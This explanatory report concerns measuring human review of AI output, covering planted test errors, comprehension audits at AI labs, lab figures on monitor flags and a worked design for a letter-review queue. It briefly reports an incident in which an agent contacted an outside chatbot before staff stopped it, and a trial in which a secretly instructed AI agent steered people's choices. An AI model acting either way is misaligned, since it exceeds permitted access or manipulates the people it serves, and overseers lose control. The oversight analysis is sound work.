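Records of review times and written reasons can expose careless review, but planted errors directly test whether reviewers notice mistakes. An organisation that plants errors knows from the start how many there are to find, unlike a smear laboratory that rechecks a sample of negative slides.

### Planted threats in airport X-rays

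Airports have planted threats in this way for more than twenty years. Screeners look at X-ray images of passengers' bags, nearly all of which are harmless. Threat image projection software adds a prerecorded image of a bomb, gun, knife or other prohibited item to the X-rays of some real bags, usually 1% to 4% of them.

A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the software immediately shows whether the item was a projection. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it, in case the bag contains a real weapon. If it wasn't, staff inspect the bag. A screener who doesn't respond to a projection within a set time gets a message that they missed it, as Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) describe in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*. The software records each screener's hit rate, the share of projected threats they caught. European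 Union rules require extra training for screeners whose rate falls below a threshold.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, tested whether this score reflects how well people detect real threats. They analysed nearly 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared hit rates with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people recruited by the airport tried to get real prohibited items through security in their baggage. The odds that a screener caught the item rose by almost half for each standard deviation increase in hit rate (roughly the typical distance between a screener and the average).

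So the score separates better screeners from worse ones, but it overstates how well they all detect real items, because they caught a smaller share of those (79%) than of the projected ones. It also doesn't count false alarms, so a screener who pressed the button for every bag would have a perfect hit rate.

A score based on a few planted items is mostly luck, because some items are much harder to spot than others. Researchers measure this with reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.7 for comparing groups and at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences for the person. On average, a screener had to see 125 projections in half a year to reach 0.7 and 214 to reach 0.8. In the last half-year, reaching 0.8 took 324 projections, because most screeners were by then catching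 over 90% of them and their scores hardly differed.

Few review queues are that busy. An organisation that planted errors in 3% of 400 letters a week would plant 12, and each of five reviewers would need about ten months to see 100. The airport's numbers won't carry over exactly. An organisation of this size could measure its team's detection rate within a few months but would struggle to rank individual reviewers. With 100 planted errors across the team and a detection rate of 80%, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way.

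### Whether planted threats keep screeners attentive

Airports also use projections to keep screeners alert. People tend to miss things they rarely see, so adding fake threats should make screeners look harder, and feedback should keep them motivated. In the letter queue, 12 planted errors on top of eight real ones would more than double the number to find.

The evidence for this effect at real checkpoints is thin. Buser and colleagues give it as one of the aims of projection but didn't test it, and every screener in their data saw projections, so there was no comparison group. Hit rates rose over the four years, possibly because screeners stayed attentive, became more skilled or learned to recognise the images. The airport used two collections of about 1,000 images each, showing each object from four angles, and replaced at least a tenth of the images a year. An average screener saw 345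 projections every half-year, so over four years they would have seen most of the objects several times.

Buser and colleagues warn that projections may cause a new kind of mistake, because a screener used to seeing threats only as projections may wrongly assume that a bag is safe once the software reports that the suspicious object wasn't a projection. They recommend continuing covert tests partly for this reason.

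### Artificial errors and real harm

A planted error is a poor test if people can tell it was planted. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked people to rate X-ray images with threats projected into them. About 24% of the images contained a visible flaw, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and 34% had either a flaw or an unrealistic scenario. Flaws or unrealistic scenarios appeared in 8% of the images with threats projected into a piece of baggage and 65% of those with threats projected onto loose items in a tray.

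The same researchers later measured how much the flaws mattered, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025). They had 83 professional screeners search images from an airport. Threats were easier to find when they lay at an odd angle to everything else in the bag, as they did in about one image in six. Impossible positions made no measurable difference. The researchers estimate that without the odd angles, screeners at the airport would have missed 12.8% of projections instead of 11.7%. Airports can reduce this small distortion by projecting threats into moderately full bags.

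Text is easier to alter without visible traces, but whoever plants the errors may keep planting the same kind. If every planted error is a wrong amount, reviewers will learn to check amounts and may stop checking names. The measured detection rate would then rise even as reviewers caught fewer real errors.

A screener who misses a projected bomb lets through a harmless bag, because the bomb exists only on the screen, but a reviewer who misses a planted error approves a letter that contains it. The software then has to hold the letter back and restore the correct version, which needs its own review. If an organisation plants 12 errors a week and its reviewers miss 70% of them, they will approve about 440 planted errors a year. If the restoring step fails once in a hundred times, four or five people a year will receive wrong letters because of the test. Anthropic avoided this problem in its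 experiment with coding agents by changing only the text that testers saw. Organisations that can't stop an item after approval shouldn't plant errors in it.

### Asking people to explain what they approved

Planted errors also test only for mistakes that somebody thought of. A researcher may catch every one and still have little idea how the work they approved functions. Bodkin and colleagues found that comments per line were falling in open-source AI projects, and they propose that AI laboratories question their staff to test whether they understand such work. They quote an Anthropic employee who describes days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why".

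Their proposal, published in October 2026, calls these sessions comprehension audits. The auditors are outside experts who work inside the laboratory for months and learn its systems as a new employee would. They follow upcoming releases, experiments and code changes, and choose contributions to audit, some at random and others because they are important or show signs of superficial review. A contribution is a piece of work with its own purpose, such as a finished experiment or a change in how the company trains a model, and may span many pull requests or hundreds of agent runs.

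The auditors study the code, results and decision records without telling the contributors, then call a meeting at short notice. For up to about ninety minutes, the contributors explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI tools to find and display material, but not to analyse it or produce answers. They must say when an answer rests on something they learned after finishing the work.

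At least one person must be able to answer for each important aspect of the work, but no one has to know all of it. The auditors expect the team to have a thorough grasp of the design, the code's behaviour and its own process, and to know the findings and their analysis well. They don't expect anyone to explain a model's behaviour beyond what the field understands.

The contribution then passes, passes on condition that the team fills certain gaps, or fails. A single critical gap means it fails. The laboratory must then pause every release that depends on the contribution, including internal releases, until the auditors verify the fix. After repeated failures, a whole unit can lose its permission to release anything. Teams can appeal, but the pause stays in force during the appeal.

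Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented case. A team has built software that compares versions of a model and automatically passes the best one to other teams. Coding agents wrote about 70% of it. The team lead explains the design well, but when an auditor asks what happens to a test run that stops early, the lead wrongly answers that the software leaves it out of the ranking. The software actually replaces the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run can rank first because of substituted scores. Nobody present knows whether this has happened. The contribution fails, although someone had reviewed every pull request.

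In a second invented case, an engineer reran a test after an odd result and kept only the second run. She can describe what she did and which causes she never ruled out, but she can't justify discarding the first run. Her team passes, with advice to be more rigorous. The auditors grade understanding, which Bodkin and colleagues treat as separate from scientific judgement, so a team can pass even if its work is wrong.

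### How many audits it takes

Auditors can examine only a fraction of what a laboratory produces. If a share f of contributions would fail, and auditors pick n of them at random, the chance that they find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

Each audit misses the problem with probability 1 − f, and the problem stays hidden only if all n audits miss it. The table shows how many audits are needed, as calculated by Bodkin and colleagues.

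| Share of contributions that would fail | 50% chance of finding one | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |

If 25% of contributions would fail an audit, 17 audits in three months have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, 17 audits have a 58% chance of finding one, and 90 audits are needed for a 99% chance. Bodkin and colleagues therefore want auditors to rely more on warning signs when failures are rare.

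Finding one failure is a modest goal for an audit, since a single failure is a warning that something may be wrong but little guide to how much. Even if all 17 contributions pass, the true failure rate could be as high as about 16% (at 95% confidence).

The formula also assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If they recognise only half, f is effectively 12.5% instead of 25%, and a 99% chance of finding at least one failure takes 35 audits. The formula further assumes that failures are independent, but in practice they may cluster in one overworked team, which a small random sample could miss.

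### Objections to the audits

The audits take a lot of the auditors' time and fairly little of anyone else's. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would occupy two auditors full time for three months, or about 1,000 hours in total, which is about 45 auditor hours per contribution. Laboratory staff would spend about 150 hours, not counting the time needed to train the auditors and give them access. At the planned pace of two audits a week, one pair of auditors could complete 17 in a quarter, but 90 would take four pairs. People with the necessary expertise are scarce, and Bodkin and colleagues accept that the method may not extend far beyond the leading laboratories.

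Contributors might also cram for the meeting. The short notice and follow-up questions are meant to prevent this, since people with rehearsed answers tend to struggle when asked "why" a second time. These measures should work against people who memorise a summary, but less well against a capable engineer who spends two days reading code that an agent wrote. She understands the code by the time of the meeting, so the auditors have to judge from old records whether she understood it when she approved it. Still, the laboratory will then have someone who knows how the code works, which it may not have had before.

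Staff could be blamed for failures caused by a workload their managers imposed. The proposal forbids disciplinary action and any effect on performance reviews, and it makes understanding a collective duty. Auditors must allow for nerves and for people working in a second language, and an executive is responsible for correcting any failure. These protections are sensible, but a rule against retaliation can do little about colleagues knowing whose answers held up the release.

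Auditors have reason to be lenient if the laboratory pays them or can withdraw their access. Bodkin and colleagues would prefer mandatory audits by firms that the laboratory doesn't choose. They concede that today's few auditors depend mainly on voluntary cooperation, which puts their independence in doubt.

In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier caught far more dangerous commands than the testers did, so a laboratory could reply that AI systems review code better than tired people do. Bodkin and colleagues welcome AI review but argue that nobody has yet shown it to be enough without people who understand the system.

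The most serious weakness is that nobody has tried the audits. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the grading rules as immature. Their pilot would check whether two auditors grading separately agree at least 90% of the time, and whether the work fits the time allowed. It wouldn't show whether the audits detect a lack of understanding. If every team passed, the staff might understand their work or the auditors might be asking the wrong questions, and the results wouldn't show which. A form of planted error could test this too. A few volunteers could present work they had no part in, without the auditors knowing, and a good audit should fail them.

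### What laboratories publish about human review

Anthropic and OpenAI publish some figures on how much of their agents' work people look at. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues collect these figures in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (November 2026), a report for Apollo Research, which also tests both companies' AI monitors. These monitors read records of what agents did and flag suspicious behaviour.

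At Anthropic, monitors flag roughly 100,000 records a week. Other AI systems filter and summarise the flags, and people then review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. Since the monitors flag one or two records in a thousand, people review roughly one record in one to two million. OpenAI's figures imply that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its coding agents' records reached a human reviewer.

These tiny shares are less alarming and less informative than they look. They count only dedicated safety review, so they leave out any reading by the engineer who set an agent to work, who may have read all of its output. Anthropic's numbers cover only its most-used internal platform, and the two companies count different things. A small share could even be adequate if the monitors send the right cases for review.

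None of this measures understanding, since 50 reviewed records could mean 50 careful investigations or 50 clicks. Anthropic has written that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its summarising and human review steps, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. Both companies report how often people step in to correct an agent, which Bodkin and colleagues consider the closest thing to a measure of comprehension. But someone can send work back because a test failed, without reading any of it.

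### Time to review and patch

Pistillo and colleagues want the US government to set a disclosure standard that includes time-to-review-and-patch, which is how long staff take to review a problem and adequately fix it. They add up the delays from the agent's action to the monitor's flag, from the flag to the start of human review, and from the review to the fix.

An incident that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 shows why it is useful to record when a problem is flagged, when review begins, and when someone intervenes. An agent found a way to contact an outside chatbot. A monitor flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but another two and a half hours passed before anyone stopped the run. Nearly 90% of the total delay came after review began, so a company that reported only how soon its staff opened the case would have seemed very fast.

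The measure could also show when reviewers are overloaded. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and people kept reviewing 50 a week, the backlog would take almost two years to clear. Staff would presumably work faster in an emergency, but Pistillo and colleagues doubt that this would be enough. They suggest that a sudden increase in the time needed to clear the backlog could alert a government that it may need to intervene.

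Time-to-review-and-patch, though, is almost useless as evidence of careful review. It rewards speed, which a minimum review time is meant to limit. A reviewer who dismisses every flag as a false alarm after two seconds will lower the average. The definition does require an adequate fix, but someone has to check that the fixes and dismissals were right.

Pistillo and colleagues therefore also propose planting flaws among the agents' work, such as a code change that gives attackers hidden access. The company would report the share that neither its monitors nor its staff caught. Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of this kind on the people who review what the monitors flag. But the combined figure would hide how much those people contribute. If monitors catch 95% of the flaws, 5% get through when people catch none of the rest, and 4.5% when they catch a tenth. A regulator who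 wants to know whether human review works would need the human detection rate separately.

A second proposed test would measure click-through approval more directly. A company would slip flawed proposals from AI agents into the decisions it reserves for people, such as whether to release a model, and report how many the decision-makers rejected. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people chose an option 86% of the time when their AI agent had secretly been told to favour it. That figure alone doesn't show how often they would have chosen the option anyway. The planted proposals would be more informative, provided that the company also reported how many sound proposals the same people rejected.

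## A worked design for a queue of AI-drafted documents

Item-by-item decisions, minimum review times, planted errors and rechecks all take up the same reviewers' time, so an organisation has to plan them together. An invented company uses an AI system to draft 400 customer letters a day (the earlier examples had 400 a week). Its five reviewers each have five hours a day for this work, and a proper review takes six minutes on average. These figures are also invented, but six minutes is plausible. *For the record*, a review of research on AI tools that write up medical consultations, reports that clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft.

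### Forty hours of work and 25 hours to do it

Reviewing 400 letters for six minutes each takes 40 hours. The reviewers have 25 hours, enough for 250 letters. The time available divided by the time needed, which Naito calls the coverage ratio, is 0.625 here. Either 150 letters go out unread or the average review shrinks to three minutes and 45 seconds.

Suppose 150 of the letters are high-risk because they state a payment, refuse a claim or answer a complaint, and 4% of these (six a day) contain a serious error. The other 250 are routine, and 0.8% of them (two a day) are wrong. A six-minute review catches 80% of errors. For shorter reviews, the table uses the search formula from Lijo, in which reviewers find fewer errors in each extra minute than in the one before.

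| Option | Reviewer hours a day | Wrong high-risk letters sent a day | All wrong letters sent a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire four more reviewers and review everything | 45 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Stop drafting 150 of the routine letters with AI and review the rest | 25 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Review 250 letters chosen at random and send the others unread | 25 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Review all 400 for 3 minutes 45 seconds each | 25 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
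| Review all the high-risk letters and 100 routine ones | 25 | 1.2 | 2.6 |

Eight reviewers would have exactly the 40 hours needed, but a single absence would put them behind, so the table assumes nine.

Having the AI draft fewer letters gives the lowest number of wrong letters, but that number leaves out mistakes in the 150 letters that staff must now write another way. It may still take the least staff time. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) point out in *Queue & AI* that AI drafting reduces a team's workload only if reviewing a draft, plus the average time spent repairing errors that slip through, takes less time than doing the task by hand. If a clerk can complete a routine letter from a template in five minutes, an AI draft that needs six minutes of review wastes time.

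Giving every letter a shorter review works better than leaving 150 random letters unread, because reviewers find errors fastest in the first minutes of a review. But this assumes that reviewers search steadily, which is doubtful when they have no time to spare. Reviewing by risk takes the same 25 hours and lets through little more than half as many wrong high-risk letters, so the company chooses it.

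The company then needs a way to sort the letters by risk. AWS recommends fixed rules rather than a language model that reads the same material, because text in it could lead the model to rate a request as low-risk. A fixed rule could treat any letter with an amount, a refusal or a complaint number as high-risk. AWS would be stricter, since it lists all external communications among the higher-risk operations.

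Sorting by risk leaves some letters unread, so any errors in them go uncorrected. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026), which studies how to divide limited human effort among AI assessments, warns that AI errors tend to repeat across cases and that some groups' work may get less human scrutiny. If the system misstates the appeal deadline in one letter about parking permits, it may do so in all of them. The company should therefore keep reviewing a random sample of routine letters.

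It can't easily justify dropping that sample. Lijo calculates that a reviewer would need to audit 352 drafts in a row without finding an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is at most 0.85%. If the true rate is 0.8%, the chance of such a run is about 6%.

The final plan also sets aside time for measurement and for busy days.

| Work | Letters a day | Hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk letters, all reviewed | 150 | 15 |
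| Routine letters, chosen at random | 50 | 5 |
| Letters with planted errors | 6 | 0.6 |
| Rechecks by a second reader | 14 | 1.4 |
| Spare time for escalations, corrections and busy days | – | 3 |

Reviewing 50 routine letters instead of 100 raises the number of wrong letters sent from about 2.6 a day to 2.9, but it lets the company find out whether its assumed detection rate of 80% is correct.

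### What the reviewer records

Each item is a letter to one customer, with its attachments. Reviewers open letters one at a time, and the screen has no "approve all" button.

| Disposition | What the reviewer enters | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The fact that settles the case, and its source | The letter goes out |
| Edit | The same, plus the correction | The corrected letter goes out, and the software logs the change |
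| Reject | The same, plus what the draft got wrong | Someone redrafts the letter, and it returns to the queue |
| Escalate | The question the reviewer can't answer | A named senior colleague decides while the letter waits |

Reviewers must give a short, case-specific reason for every decision except escalation. The reason must be a fact that software can check, because hospital doctors who had to justify overriding alerts often entered nothing useful. For a refund letter, it might be "£84.20, claim note of 3 May". Reviewers enter it before seeing the draft's figure, so accepting and rejecting start with the same work. If each entry takes 15 seconds, the team spends about 50 minutes a day on this, which is already included in the six minutes per letter.

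Checking one fact isn't enough to review a whole letter. The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026) tells reviewers of low-risk internal documents to check names, dates, amounts, thresholds, policy references and conclusions. Letters to customers need at least those checks. Reviewers also need a list of what each type of letter must contain, because omissions may be especially hard to notice, as *For the record* reports.

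In its guidance, Oregon accepts an ordinary sign-off as sufficient human review in many cases. This keeps paperwork down, but a sign-off doesn't show whether the person read the document. Oregon also accepts sampling for repetitive processes such as AI-assisted text scanning. The letter company could make a similar exception for letters that differ only in name and date, by reviewing the template as a separate item and again whenever it changes.

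Escalated letters need a deadline. AWS advises sending a request to a second person if the first doesn't respond in time, or falling back on a safe default, which usually means blocking the action. Blocking can also do harm, as the delayed treatments in the warfarin trial showed, so an urgent letter should reach a second senior colleague within an hour or so. If managers count completed letters, they should count escalations as completed work so that reviewers aren't penalized for admitting they are unsure.

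### Complete records of uncertain decisions

In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026) describe a review process with equally strict records at their company, Anoki. An AI system there makes 15-second video advertisements for products sold online. Other AI models, called judges, flag possible faults, such as a suitcase with a wheel in the wrong place. Reviewers give each finding a thumbs up or down. They can't submit a review until nearly all of the ad has played and they have answered every required question and voted on every finding.

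In a round of 120 ads, reviewers accepted 75% of the judge's findings about the product. The company measured the judge's precision (the share of its flags that are right) on 120 scenes from other ads, which people had labelled without seeing any AI findings. Only 26 of the judge's 56 flags on those scenes were right, a precision of 0.46.

The two figures come from different scenes, so comparing them doesn't establish that reviewers accepted many false findings. The judge flagged 70% of the scenes in the review round and 47% of the labelled ones, so the ads in the round probably had more faults, as Agarwaal and colleagues note. If the judge was equally good at telling faulty scenes from sound ones in both sets, about 65% of the scenes in the round were faulty and about 84% of its flags there were right. Reviewers would then have accepted too few findings, if anything.

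The findings seem to have strongly influenced reviewers. Two people reviewed 60 of the ads with the findings hidden and marked the product wrong in 26% of scenes on average. The majority of reviewers who saw the findings had marked it wrong in 58%. One of the two had reviewed the same ads with the findings two weeks earlier, and marked 57% of scenes then but only 19% without them. Reviewers may have missed real faults when the findings were hidden, or accepted false ones when they were shown. The company couldn't tell which, because nobody had labelled these ads independently. Reviewers did reject 153 of 187 findings about pronunciation, so they weren't accepting everything.

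The difference remained even when people without the findings spent 4.1 minutes or longer on an ad. They marked the product as wrong in 35% of scenes, while the majority of reviewers who had the findings marked it as wrong in 65% of scenes in the same ads.

The letter company would have the same problem if it relied on its dispositions, so it gives six randomly chosen approved letters a day to a second reader, who doesn't see the first reviewer's decision or any AI warnings. At the assumed rates, these rechecks will reveal a missed error only about once every five or six weeks, so the company also needs planted errors.

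If the company later adds AI warnings to the screen, reviewers should still check the parts that have no warning. In the advertisement study, people marked a script problem in 88 reviews. The judge had not flagged the script in 60 of those, so asking about the script only after a flag would have left the question out of them.

### Setting a floor from timed careful reviews

To set a review-time floor, the company first has to find out how long careful reviews take. It asks three experienced reviewers to check 100 letters of various lengths, some with planted errors, and gives them no target for speed. It keeps the times only for letters where the reviewer opened the case file and made the right decision. It then looks for a time that few careful reviews fall below, and might arrive at this rule:

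floor in seconds = 45 + 25 for every 100 words + 60 if the letter is high-risk.

The 45 seconds are for opening the case file and finding the main fact. Twenty-five seconds per 100 words is a reading speed of 240 words a minute, and the extra minute is for a second source. The minimum review time is therefore two minutes for a routine letter of 300 words and five and a half minutes for a high-risk letter of 900 words. For each type of letter, the company adjusts the numbers until about one careful review in 20 takes less than the minimum.

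A simpler rule comes from online surveys. According to *Quality Measures Within Your Survey*, Qualtrics runs a small trial and then screens out people who take less than a third of the median time, such as under five minutes for a 15-minute survey. A third of six minutes is two minutes, the same as the floor for a short routine letter. However, the letter company shouldn't keep recalculating the median from its live queue, because if all the reviewers sped up, the median and the floor would both fall.

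The floor should apply only to approvals, because a reviewer who sees the wrong customer's name can rightly reject a letter in ten seconds. The two-minute floor is also much shorter than a proper review. By Lijo's formula, two minutes of steady searching would find about 42% of errors, compared with 80% in six minutes. Approvals faster than the floor are therefore suspicious, but spending longer is only weak evidence that the reviewer checked the letter carefully.

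### Idle timers, open tabs and padding

A reviewer can get past a locked Approve button by opening a letter, answering email for two minutes and then clicking. Opening ten letters in separate tabs is even faster, because all ten timers run at once. The software should count time only while the letter or case file is at the front of the screen, and pause the timer when the reviewer stops scrolling, typing and moving the mouse.

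The timer shouldn't pause too soon, since careful reading involves long periods without typing. Two minutes of inactivity might be a reasonable threshold. Agarwaal and colleagues treated gaps of more than 15 minutes between answers as breaks, which would be far too long for six-minute reviews. Their timer also started only when the reviewer answered the first question, which was about the product, so they couldn't measure how long people spent on it. The letter company should start timing when the reviewer opens the letter.

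Elapsed time can rise as reviewers check less. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) analyses 11,429 reviews of AI agents' code by 400 repeat reviewers. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines, yet the reviews took 3.5 times as long. The study suggests that the code spent longer waiting and reviewers spent less time inspecting it.

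Even a good timer can't stop a reviewer from scrolling idly until the minimum has passed, but this padding makes recorded times bunch just above the minimum. If eight approvals a day took between 120 and 130 seconds before the company introduced a two-minute minimum, and 40 do afterwards, many of the extra 32 are probably padded.

For these reasons, a minimum review time may work better as an audit trigger than as a lock. Reviewers can approve at any time, but the company doesn't count an approval made in less than the minimum time as a review. If the letter is high-risk, the software holds it until a second reader has checked it. Careful reviewers would trigger about eight of these checks a day, which with the six random ones make up the plan's 14 rechecks. Reviewers can still handle easy letters quickly, and their times remain informative because nobody has to wait for a button to unlock.

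Here too, reviewers who learn the exact threshold can simply wait before approving. The company should tell them that it rechecks fast approvals, but not publish the number of seconds, and it should keep rechecking some slow approvals. The experiments on enforced delay didn't compare a trigger with a lock, so the argument for a trigger is based on reasoning about incentives.

### Why a long queue shortens reviews

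Tiredness and carelessness aren't the only reasons why people check less under pressure. In the model by Bartolucci and Vivo, a perfectly rational reviewer does so too. The reviewer glances at a draft and estimates the probability π that it contains an error. An error that slips through costs K. Checking for a time r reduces the remaining risk to π × e^(−kr), where k measures how good the reviewer is at finding errors. But each hour of checking has a cost θ, because the other drafts have to wait. The reviewer chooses r to minimise the total:

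θ × r + K × π × e^(−kr).

It is worth checking a little longer as long as this reduces the expected loss by more than it adds in delay. At the start of a review, the expected loss falls at a rate of k × K × π, so the reviewer checks only drafts for which

π > θ/(k × K),

and spends a time of (1/k) × ln(k × K × π/θ) on each of them.

A longer queue raises the threshold θ, so the reviewer leaves more drafts unchecked and spends less time on the rest. In one numerical example, θ rises from 10.6% to 32.9% when risky drafts become more common, although drafts arrive at the same rate. A draft with a 20% chance of error would be checked at the lower threshold but not at the higher one. For a draft with a 50% chance of error, the formula gives a review that is 73% shorter at the higher threshold.

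Waiting times also grow much faster than the workload. If drafts arrive at random and ρ is the share of the reviewers' time that the work takes up, the average wait is proportional to

ρ/(1 − ρ).

The letter company's plan fills 22 of its 25 hours, so this factor is 7.3. Two more hours of work a day would raise it to 24. The wait also grows when the time per letter varies more, for example because a few wrong letters come back as complaints that take hours to resolve.

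Bartolucci and Vivo chose their numbers for illustration and haven't fitted the model to a real workplace. They treat the reviewers as a single team and assume that a glance reveals something about the risk, but a fluent AI draft may show few warning signs. They also assume that the reviewer considers the full cost of a missed error. If customers bear most of that cost and managers complain only about the backlog, reviewers may act as if K were smaller, which raises the threshold further.

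If the model is roughly right, reminding reviewers to be careful won't help much while the queue stays long. The company has to reduce the queue or add reviewers.

### A weekly table and a rule for slowing production

The company compares volume with review depth once a week. In this invented example, it increases production for two weeks and then has to cut it.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
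|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters drafted | 2,000 | 2,300 | 2,600 | 2,000 |
| Letters needing review | 1,000 | 1,150 | 1,300 | 1,000 |
| Median active review time | 5.6 min | 5.4 min | 4.4 min | 5.5 min |
| Reviewed letters with a factual edit | 2.6% | 2.5% | 1.8% | 2.5% |
| Reviews in which the reviewer opened the case file | 97% | 95% | 81% | 96% |
| Planted errors caught | 24 of 30 | 23 of 30 | 17 of 30 | 24 of 30 |

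A factual edit changes a name, date, amount or decision. Counting every edit would mostly measure rewording. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians needed to edit nearly all AI-drafted replies to patients before sending them.

The planted letters are copies of old cases with new names and dates and no real address, so they can't reach a customer. Some should contain wrong facts and others omissions. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports six omissions in 50 AI drafts and one invented item, a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six physicians removed the invented item, and the least experienced left it in. The omissions mattered less, since physicians writing the same notes by hand left out the same items 58% of the time. The company's planted omissions should therefore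 be ones that would harm a customer, such as a missing appeal deadline.

In week 3, the median review time fell by only about a fifth, but reviewers caught 17 planted errors instead of 24. They had stopped opening the case file for many letters, which a timer alone wouldn't have revealed.

If reviewers catch 19 or fewer of the 30 planted errors, the company returns drafting the next week to the last volume at which they caught at least 24. If reviewers' true detection rate is 80%, chance alone will trigger this rule in about one week in 40. If the rate falls to 50%, the rule will be triggered in 95% of weeks. A fall to 65% would trigger it only about half the time, so the company should also watch the four-week total, which has a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

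The cut should be automatic, because a manager with a backlog will always have a reason to wait another week. Someone should look at which errors reviewers missed. If most were of a new kind, training may help more than a lower volume. The company could also have avoided the week 3 problem by refusing the week 2 increase, which used up all the spare time.

### Comparing the indicators

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* pairs each condition for effective oversight with an indicator. In the letter queue, some of the main indicators can mislead more easily than others.

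| Indicator | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Median review time against the time available, and queue length | Overload, often before errors rise | Reviewers can pad their times |
| Missing fields in decision records | Skipped steps | A completed field can be meaningless |
| Judgements recorded before the machine's answer appears, and how often they differ from it | Whether reviewers consulted the case themselves | For a letter, it may cover only one fact |
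| Overrides compared with the machine's measured error rate | Reviewers who never intervene | Random rejections can produce a normal rate |
| Planted errors caught | The share of known errors that reviewers notice | Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones |

The override rate is most useful when it is very high or very low. A reviewer who checks 200 letters a week should correct or reject about five. If the detection rate is 80%, the chance that the reviewer finds no errors in a week is less than 1%.

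*Builder, Defender, Breaker* also recommends periodically testing how many planted faults reviewers catch when they work unaided, which helps explain a poor result in the queue. A reviewer who catches 80% of faults in an unhurried test but 50% in the queue probably has too much to do, while one who catches 50% in both needs training.

The company can check whether the planted errors are realistic by dividing the share of the AI's own errors that reviewers miss by the share of planted errors they miss. The paper proposes this ratio as a measure of whether a checker shares the machine's blind spots. If reviewers miss 20% of planted errors but rechecks suggest that they miss 40% of the AI's own, the ratio is 2, and the planted errors make review look better than it is. At six random rechecks a day, though, the company would need a year or more to estimate the ratio even roughly.

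The paper also offers the hypothesis that, at high volume, auditing a sample of what a machine does within set limits catches more errors than approving every item. Nobody has yet tested this directly. Lijo's formula predicts the opposite for the routine letters. With five hours a day, reviewers could check 50 of them for six minutes each and catch 16% of all errors in routine letters, or check all 250 for 72 seconds each and catch 28%. Sampling would do better if reviewers approved most of the 250 without really searching for errors, or if one error found in the sample led the company to correct a whole batch. The company could test this by alternating the two methods each week, with the same hours and the same kinds of planted errors in each.
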